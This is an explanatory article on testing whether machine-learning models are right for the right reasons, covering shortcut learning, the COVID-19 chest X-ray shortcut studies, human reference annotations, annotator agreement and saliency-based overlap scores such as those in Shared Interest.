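# Measuring whether an AI model is right for the right reasons, and using the result to decide on release

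## Why a correct answer can rest on the wrong reason

A machine-learning model is a computer program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build one that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign, they collect photographs that doctors have already labelled, called the training data. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers test the finished model on labelled photographs that were not used in the fitting, called the test data. The model's accuracy is the share of test items it labels correctly. Evaluators use much the same method to test models on X-rays, or to test language models (models that produce text) on exam questions.

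A model's accuracy on a test set doesn't show how it arrived at its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved around. A larger test set with the same layout would not have revealed this, because all three rules score well on such pictures.

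Location here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the right answer in the available data but does not make it right. Shortcuts also occur in text. Geirhos and colleagues report that, on one collection of written arguments, the early language model BERT could beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". A model is right for the right reasons when its correct answers rest on features or arguments that competent people accept as grounds for them. Researchers often call this agreement between the model's grounds and people's "alignment", a narrower sense of the word than an AI system sharing human values.

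People decide which reasons count as right, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human judgement. A network could detect a real sign of disease that no doctor has described, and a doctor inspecting it would then object to a good reason. A mismatch with human reasons therefore justifies investigation, but it takes further evidence to show that the cue is a shortcut.

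Shortcuts matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. Even a trivial shift can cause errors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with photographs of defect-free products. They then replaced the routine that resizes the images with a better one, which smooths out jagged edges. The detector went from missing 4% of defective items to missing 26%. Its scores had depended partly on very fine pixel detail unrelated to the defects, which the new routine removed.

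Psychologists have long described this gap as one between performance, the observed score on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to image classifiers. Performance can overstate competence, as with the rats described by Geirhos and colleagues. The rats seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, until the experimenters controlled for smell and found that they had been smelling the paint. Performance can also be worse than competence would allow. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. Firestone points out that models receive images differently from people and must choose from different labels, and either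 difference can produce a bad score in a model whose underlying competence is sound.

### Four combinations of answer and reason

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reason behind it can be acceptable or not, which gives four combinations. Accuracy measures only whether the answer is right. Whoever decides whether to release a model, restrict it to certain users or places, or withhold it also needs to know whether the reason is acceptable, because the four combinations call for different decisions.

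People hope that a model which scores well on a test got its answers right for the right reasons. If it did, there is some reason to expect it to be right elsewhere too, because whatever makes a lesion malignant in one clinic also makes it malignant in another.

A model can answer correctly by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. This raises its accuracy as much as answering for the right reason, but the model will stay right only while the cue keeps accompanying the answer. If such answers make up a large part of the score, the score doesn't predict how the model will perform at sites where the cue and the answer might not occur together. The developers can retrain the model, limit it to sites where someone has checked that the cue still holds, or withhold it.

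A model that gives a wrong answer for a right reason has made an ordinary mistake, of the kind doctors also make. Its output depended on the lesion, but the lesion was hard to judge or the photograph was poor. A test set measures the rate of such mistakes reasonably well, so the release decision depends on whether that rate is tolerable and whether a sharper camera or a second reader would lower it.

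A wrong answer given for a wrong reason does harm in use, but it is the most useful thing to find during testing because it exposes the cue the model relied on. However, the model may give no such answers on a test set from the same source as the training data.

### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a test set contains photographs of 500 malignant and 500 benign lesions. A coloured sticker lies next to the lesion in 400 of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones, perhaps because one clinic marked harmless spots that way. Model A classifies each photograph by the lesion and is right 85% of the time on both classes. Model B outputs "benign" whenever there is a sticker. Otherwise, it classifies by the lesion and is right 75% of the time.

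Models A and B each get 850 of the 1,000 photographs right, a score of 85%. Model B's correct answers cover all 400 stickered lesions, 75 of the 100 benign lesions without a sticker, and 375 of the 500 malignant ones.

Suppose both models are then used at a clinic that also sees 500 lesions of each class, but where 40% of the lesions in each class carry a sticker. Model A classifies lesions as before and misses 75 of the 500 cancers. Model B labels all 200 stickered cancers benign and misses a quarter of the other 300, so it misses 275 in total, and its accuracy falls to 65%.

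| | Model A, in either place | Model B, test set | Model B, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, from the lesion | 850 | 450 | 450 |
| Right answer, from the sticker | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong answer, from the lesion | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong answer, from the sticker | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 65% |
| Cancers missed, of 500 | 75 | 125 | 275 |

Nearly half of Model B's correct answers came from the sticker. The zero in its test column means that the sticker never led to a wrong answer, so nobody reading through the model's errors would have come across a sticker.

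More generally, let *s* be the share of lesions in each class that carry a sticker. Stickered lesions give Model B a score of 50%, since it gets all the benign ones and none of the malignant ones, and the rest give it 75%. Its accuracy is therefore

0.5*s* + 0.75(1 − *s*) = 0.75 − 0.25*s*,

and out of 500 cancers it misses 125 + 375*s*. Even in a clinic with no stickers at all it reaches only 75%. The other ten points on the test set came entirely from the fact that stickers appeared on benign lesions alone. In a clinic that kept to that habit Model B would go on scoring 85%, and its users would have no complaint until the habit changed.

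A careful reader of the test results could have caught part of the problem. Model A is right on 85% of both the cancers and the benign lesions, while Model B is right on 75% of the cancers and 95% of the benign lesions. That difference is a reason to prefer Model A, even without considering stickers. But a model that ignores stickers can show the same imbalance if it needs strong evidence before it outputs "malignant", so the imbalance does not identify the cause. Testing Model B on a handful of malignant lesions photographed with stickers would identify it.

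The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions a similar real case, in which a skin-cancer classifier used a ruler in the photograph as an important cue because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

### The COVID-19 chest X-ray models

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce in many places, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, two doctoral students and their supervisor at the University of Washington, suspected that these networks were like Model B. They rebuilt models of this type and worked out what their outputs depended on. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

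They were suspicious because the earlier groups, with few images of a new disease to learn from, had taken images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources, medical or not, separated COVID-19 patients from everyone else almost perfectly. Janizek told the university's Allen School (2021) that with such data a system can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

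DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets. Dataset I followed earlier practice, with 112,120 negative radiographs from a single American hospital and positive images from a public collection of 408 radiographs that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Dataset II, meant to be the cleaner case, combined 96,270 radiographs from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 radiographs of COVID-19 patients from the same regional hospital system. The researchers trained a standard image network on one dataset, then tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on the other dataset, which stood in for hospitals whose images were not in the training data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of variants, because earlier groups had published training methods rather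 than trained models, and one method can produce many different networks.

Accuracy would have been a useless measure here. Only 312 of the 112,528 images in Dataset I showed COVID-19, so a program that always answered "negative" would have been right 99.7% of the time. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect sorting yields 1. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report these averages over five random splits of the data:

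| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks trained on Dataset I beat guessing by 0.49 on test data from the same source as their training data, but by only 0.26 on data from elsewhere. Measured by this margin, they lost about half of their predictive performance. The Allen School wrote that accuracy fell by half, which would be a different and much worse result. The result in the second row surprised the researchers, who had expected data from one region to offer fewer shortcuts.

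A drop in performance at new hospitals does not prove that shortcuts caused it, so the team tested other explanations. Simpler networks did no better. The task may also have differed between datasets. The journal figures in Dataset I probably showed lungs with visible disease, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, whether or not the X-ray showed anything. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19 in it. For networks trained on the Spanish data, the AUC on outside data rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

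To find the cues, the researchers used a saliency method, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19. The style of the lettering and the way patients stood in front of the machine differed between the sources.

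As a more direct test, the researchers then edited the images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. This raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. The probability for the positive image changed much less, from near certainty to about 99%. When the researchers moved the shoulders in another negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, the predicted odds rose several hundredfold, though the probability stayed under 1%. These results for single images show that a marker can change the output greatly, but not how often markers decided the answer.

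There is evidence that the networks could also detect real disease. The team trained a generative network to redraw negative radiographs to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers generally assigned the redrawn images to the new class.

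DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest could still have come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals. If men made up a larger share of COVID-19 cases at both the original and new hospitals, a network could score above chance at both from sex alone. A good result on outside data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a network relies on genuine signs of disease.

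Other cues are more common with the disease in one dataset and less common with it in another. In the Spanish data, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58% of the images in the COVID-19 collection and under 5% of those in the comparison collection. In Dataset I, the shares were 26% and 40%. A network that learned from the Spanish images to associate this projection with COVID-19 would have been more accurate on the Spanish data as a result, but less accurate on Dataset I.

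These networks probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone there used it on patients or only for research. The researchers' main advice was that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later examination of COVID-19 X-ray collections, gives that advice some support. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast alone were enough to reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

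A classifier can still have this problem when it is built on a model that others have already trained on many images. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose medical image model, using data much like Dataset I. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It labelled every image from the American hospital correctly, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19 in the collection from journals and websites. PubMedCLIP had been treating images as similar because they carried similar printed text, and anyone who looked only at the overall accuracy would have missed this.

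### Where the concern came from

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw a slight head or body movement that questioners unknowingly made as the count reached the right number. Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of his sight. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for cases where a model is right for the wrong reasons.

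*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines a model as accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and as right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned both generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. The rules must fit expert knowledge because a cue like patient sex may remain predictive from one hospital to the next and still be a poor basis for a diagnosis. One of the paper's motivating cases was a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care first. It had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had given pneumonia patients with asthma better care. A hospital that acted on the model would have withdrawn that care.

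Ross and colleagues also created a shortcut on purpose. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits, and in the training images the shade of the square encoded the digit. Their network scored 99.6% on those images but 55% on test images with random shades. The same kind of network scored 96% when trained and tested without the squares.

Ross and colleagues wanted to train models out of such habits. Angie Boggust, then a graduate student at MIT, and her colleagues at MIT and IBM Research studied how to measure them across a whole dataset. Their *Shared Interest* method compares the parts of an input that mattered to a model with the parts that people marked as relevant. In the abstract, they call for accurate decisions made "for the right reasons". Boggust said in MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* that she hoped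 the work would lead others to quantify models' behaviour in ways that make sense to people. Before any such measurement can start, somebody has to produce a human reference, which is a written record of what people think the model should rely on.

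## Writing down what the model should rely on

The people making a human reference choose what to record, who records it and what instructions the recorders follow. If the reference leaves out good evidence, a sound model scores lower for using that evidence, and readers can't tell why from the score alone.

### Forms of human reference

For images, the easiest reference to make is a box or outline around the object. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, includes boxes that paid online workers drew and checked. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), all of ImageNet's validation images have boxes, but only some of its training images do. Boxes take little skill to draw, and evaluators can compare them with the output of almost any saliency method. But a box records only a location. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing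 melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with telling a doctor only where a model's evidence lay. A doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a lesion will assume that the model used it. If the same part also contains a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, the doctor can't tell which of these the model relied on.

For text, annotators mark the words or sentences that support the answer. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues collected seven such datasets and paid for some new marking. Marking a film review took about five minutes and cost roughly 70 cents per annotator, at $8.50 an hour. Marking a report of a clinical trial took a medical professional 31 minutes and cost about $13. Marked words cannot express a reason the text leaves unstated, such as common knowledge. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, therefore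 distinguishes highlights from explanations that people write freely or to a set structure.

With a list of named concepts, specialists can record what the evidence is as well as where it is. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 lesions for asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours, which are standard signs of melanoma. They left out diameter, another standard sign, because most of the photographs had no scale. The list in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* also covers the pigment network, the texture and ulceration. Using such a list takes a specialist's time for every image and limits everyone to reasons chosen in advance.

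Category trees already exist in many fields, so using one takes little work. WordNet arranges English words from the specific to the general, and the international disease classification places frontal sinusitis under respiratory infections. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use both as references in *Abstraction Alignment*. They concede that a tree may not match any one person's categories, but argue that it reflects what people have worked out collectively. With a tree, evaluators can check whether a model confuses apples with other fruit or with motorcycles, but the tree doesn't record which features make something an apple.

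In some tasks people can state the intended rule, as in the earlier example of sorting stars from moons by shape. Even then, competent people may hold two different rules. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) tested language models on inferences such as "Two and two do not make five, so if two and two make five, a blue car is parked outside." This inference is valid in textbook logic, but almost everyone else rejects it. Models trained to reason at length before answering accepted it nearly every time, so they scored close to 0% against everyday judgement, though the same answers would have scored close to 100% against formal logic.

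References take the most work to produce when experts have to explain their reasoning. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of diagnoses of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and another that took four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers. For *T-FIX* itself, ten specialists agreed on general criteria for each of seven tasks. Each criterion holds one piece of knowledge, such as that sepsis is more likely to progress rapidly in people over 65, so graders can split any new explanation into single points and compare them with the list. To save the specialists' time, a language model drafted the criteria from published research, and the specialists left about 90% of them unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the specialists may have accepted them because people tend to accept a reasonable list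 they are given. Comparing the criteria with a list that specialists wrote without a draft would help to show which explanation is right, which matters when the reference will be used to grade other language models.

### What the model must, may and must not use

Judging a model's reasons requires sorting evidence into three groups, though most of these references use only two, relevant and irrelevant. The model must use the features that a competent person would need to justify the answer. It may use features that such a person would accept as supporting evidence but not require. It must not use features that no competent person would accept as evidence, even if they predict the answer well in the available data. Which features belong in each group depends on the task, as these invented examples show.

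| Task | Must use | May use | Must not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a photograph "locomotive" | The locomotive | The train tracks | The photographer's watermark |
| Judge whether a lesion is malignant | The lesion | The skin around it | A sticker or ruler |
| Warn drivers that a train is coming | The train | A lowered barrier | The tracks |

Tracks are fair evidence that a large vehicle on them is a locomotive, but they are useless for warning drivers that a train is coming, because they are there either way. The skin around a lesion is in the middle column because a dermatologist who tried *Shared Interest* thought it might be informative.

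A plain outline of the object cannot express these differences. It treats everything outside it as background, including both tracks and stickers. *Shared Interest* includes a photograph that a model correctly labelled as an electric locomotive by relying on the tracks, and another in which a model mislabelled a white dog as an arctic fox, apparently because of the snow. Both the tracks and the snow were outside the box around the object. The outline also treats everything inside it as equally good evidence. An outline of the chest on an X-ray would include signs of the patient's sex, which the COVID-19 networks could recognise but which is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

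Singla and Feizi (2021) discovered in *Salient ImageNet* how much the wording matters when asking online workers to separate an object's core features from spurious ones. They first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers put a dog's limbs in that group, since a dog is still recognisable without them. The researchers then defined core features as parts of the object and spurious features as things that merely tend to appear with it. Limbs now counted as core, but under this definition train tracks are as spurious as a watermark. Neither definition addresses whether a feature is fair evidence for the label.

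Nobody can list every forbidden cue in advance, and Singla and Feizi's procedure also helps with this because it starts from the cues that a network responded to. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal units, or features, that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. They showed workers the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, with the active area highlighted. Five workers judged whether the area lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357 of them, including 15 in which all five were spurious. The method can miss cues with no particular location, and Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

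### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two competent people mark different evidence for the same answer, a model cannot match both. Evaluators therefore have several people annotate the same items and measure how much they agree. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when most of the material is unmarked, because two people who each mark a few words at random will still agree on most words, simply because both left them unmarked.

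Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person marks something, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark ten words in a 100-word film review, and five of their words are the same.

| | Ben marked | Ben did not mark |
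|---|---|---|
| Ana marked | 5 | 5 |
| Ana did not mark | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 words, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would mark a word with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9, which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

A similar percentage can accompany a much higher kappa. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers agreed on about 95% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.90. These figures imply that chance would have produced agreement only about half the time. The readers were agreeing on the label, though, and two doctors can agree on a diagnosis while pointing to different signs. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators, and *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks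 and radiologists* applied it to five radiologists.

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 for agreement on which words to mark in six of their seven datasets, and call the agreement substantial or better. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because on three datasets they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. The 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. The seventh dataset, the clinical trials, has no kappa because only one medical professional marked each document, and the researchers expected experts to agree but did not check.

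Low agreement between annotators makes a model's score harder to interpret. A model that relied on exactly Ana's ten words would match her perfectly, but only half of its words would match Ben's. A difference of that size between two models could come entirely from the choice of annotator. Reports should therefore publish the agreement among annotators alongside the model's agreement with them. *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* reports both, with a kappa of 0.85 between its model's highlighted areas and the radiologists' consensus, and 0.82 among the radiologists. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a consensus is usually easier to match than an individual.

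If people disagree because the instructions are vague, the instructions can be rewritten. But when there are several sound routes to the same answer, it is better to keep several references than to force one. Havaldar and colleagues made their criteria replaceable for this reason, although their own experts reached consensus.

High agreement doesn't make a reference right, because annotators who follow the same narrow instruction will agree with one another. In one of the *ERASER* datasets, people judged how two sentences were related and marked the words that showed it. When the sentences were neutral towards each other, the rules allowed marks only in the second sentence. If a model had relied on words in the first, those words would not have matched any annotator's marks.

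### How references go wrong

Annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. DeYoung and colleagues found that 7.45% of the text was marked in the ordinary validation set of film reviews, compared with 19.10% in a smaller set where they asked for all the supporting evidence. For clinical trials, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. A model that used the evidence missing from the ordinary marks would seem to be relying on irrelevant words if it were scored against them.

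The marked words may not be enough to reach the answer. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested how well models could still make their predictions from those words alone. On five of six datasets, RoBERTa, the most accurate model, did this less well than simpler models. It may have been using shortcuts or good evidence that people had not marked, and the result doesn't show which. Some answers also leave almost nothing to mark. In a collection of comments labelled as personal attacks or not, annotators marked few words in the harmless ones, presumably because a harmless comment contains no attack.

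Merging several people's marks changes the reference again. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) builds two references from HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. One includes every word that any annotator marked, and the other includes only the words they all marked. For Ana and Ben, the first would contain 15 words and the second five. The five shared words are reasonable candidates for what the model must use, and the other ten for what it may use. Neither reference identifies what the model must not use, because nobody asked the annotators to mark that.

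When experts disagree about the right label, a reference that records one set of reasons for it presents a disputed judgement as settled. For example, radiologists sort breast density on a mammogram into four categories, A to D, and often disagree about cases on the border between B and C.

A reference from one expert also contains that expert's habits, such as drawing generous outlines or always citing a favourite sign. The usual remedy is to combine references from several experts. For *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, two experienced radiologists and two trainees outlined vertebral fractures on 27 X-rays, and an algorithm merged the four outlines into one. Merging evens out individual habits but keeps any that all four learned in the same hospital.

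### Whether people's concepts are the right standard

All these repairs assume that a careful enough record of human reasons would be the right standard. The strongest objection is that a model may rely on better reasons than people do, and it would then score worse for using them, even if the record of human reasons were perfect.

The clearest evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless emerged inside it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in it that humans lacked.

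"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap: Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The paper searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that were stronger in the preferred lines, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. It kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. It then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those patterns better than human games did.

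Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the enemy king so that it can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth less by the usual count. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move instead.

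Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, and there was no comparison group that studied other positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. An answer also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Still, a reference compiled from accepted chess principles would have counted some of AlphaZero's reasons as errors. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report something similar in another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

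Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, extend the objection from chess to language. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. When researchers name a unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" because it responds to positive and negative reviews, the familiar word encourages them to assume that the unit matches the human idea. Hewitt and colleagues propose using new words for machine concepts. As a demonstration, they trained a new word into the language model Gemma to stand for the model's own notion of a good response. Gemma then rated its own answers. Those it had written when asked for extremely "good" responses in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and those it had written when asked for the opposite averaged 3.2.

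The experiment shows that a new word can steer a model, but it doesn't show that existing words can't describe the same concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept, and object mainly that it would be cumbersome. An evaluator can tolerate a cumbersome entry in a reference, but the harder problem is that nobody can write the entry until someone has noticed the concept.

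As with signs of disease that no doctor has described, a mismatch should be investigated rather than automatically treated as a fault. This is easy in chess, because the result of the game shows whether an odd idea works. When a medical model relies on an unfamiliar cue, researchers can check whether the cue still predicts the disease where patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. They can also ask specialists to study examples and look for a medical explanation. Depending on the results, they move the cue into the group the model may use or the group it must not use.

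Sometimes the investigation shows that the reference was wrong. Medical experts working with Boggust and colleagues compared the codes in a set of hospital records with the international disease classification. Some of the mismatches came from known flaws in the classification, several of which the World Health Organization had recently corrected. After such a correction, evaluators have to rescore earlier models, because results from the old and new references are not comparable.

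## Measuring the overlap between what the model used and what people marked

When the human reference is a set of marked pixels or words, evaluators compare it with the pixels or words that influenced the model's output. They usually identify these with a saliency method. Some saliency methods calculate importance from the model's internal numbers, while others change the input and record how the output changes.

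### How saliency methods work

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe a method of the calculating kind. An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, such as "dog". Suppose for a moment that the dog score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

The weight *w*₁ would then be how much the score changes when pixel 1 gets one unit brighter, and the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, would matter most. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves almost like one for very small changes to a single image. The weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the dog score with respect to each pixel, together called the gradient. A computer finds all of them in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation developers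 use in training. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the minus signs and, for a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values for red, green and blue. That leaves one number per pixel, which software can display as a heatmap.

Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. If a network already assigns "dog" a probability close to 1, making the dog's ear slightly darker may hardly change the score, even though removing the ear would change it noticeably.

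LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes large changes instead and needs no access to the inside of the model. For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of the patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its probability for the class in question.
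4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are present, using no more than a chosen number of patches.

The simple formula is again a weighted sum. If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for an altered copy *z*, *g*(*z*′) the formula's prediction from the list *z*′ of patches left in that copy, and π(*z*) the copy's weight, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

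Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Each patch's coefficient in *g* is its saliency. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shortcut was easy to see in a heatmap because snow occupies a definite part of the picture. LIME would do much worse with Ribeiro and colleagues' own example of a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia tone isn't confined to any one patch.

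Medical studies mostly use a third method, Grad-CAM. It works on one of the last layers of an image network, where the picture has been reduced to a coarse grid with many features for each cell. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each feature by its effect on the class score, adds up the weighted features in each cell, keeps only the positive totals and stretches the grid back to the size of the image. The grid can be as coarse as ten cells by ten, so the heatmap shows smooth blobs, whereas gradient maps tend to be scattered and noisy.

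All of these methods can misidentify what a model relied on. Boggust cautioned in MIT News that *Shared Interest* is only as good as the saliency method it uses.

### The three scores

*Shared Interest* calls the set of features that people marked *G*, for ground truth, and the set that the saliency method picked out *S*. It compares them with three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|.
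- Ground truth coverage is the share of the marked features that the model used, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|.
- Saliency coverage is the share of the features the model used that people had marked, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|.

Suppose people marked 100 pixels, the saliency method picked out 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets. Together the two sets cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120 = 0.50. Ground truth coverage is 60/100 = 0.60, and saliency coverage is 60/80 = 0.75.

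Now suppose another annotator draws a looser box of 200 pixels, which contains the whole of the old box and ten more of the salient pixels. The salient pixels and the new box share 70 pixels and together cover 210. IoU drops to 0.33 and ground truth coverage to 0.35, while saliency coverage rises to 0.88, although the model has not changed. Even if the new box had contained all 80 salient pixels, IoU would have been only 80/200 = 0.40.

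A large box also makes high saliency coverage easy to get. If the box fills 70% of the photograph, pixels picked at random will average a saliency coverage of 0.70, and a model that reaches 0.75 has done little better than chance. The same 0.75 would be strong evidence that the model used the marked region if the box filled a tenth of the photograph. None of the three scores corrects for this, so evaluators also have to report the score random pixels would get.

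### Choosing the cut-off

Gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM all produce numbers on a continuous scale, while the three scores need a set. Somebody has to decide how salient a pixel must be to count as one the model used. In the example above, the 80 salient pixels might have been the top 80 in a longer ranking. This is what could happen to the scores with other cut-offs, against the original box of 100 pixels:

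| Pixels kept | Of these, inside the box | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Top 80 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Top 160 | 85 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

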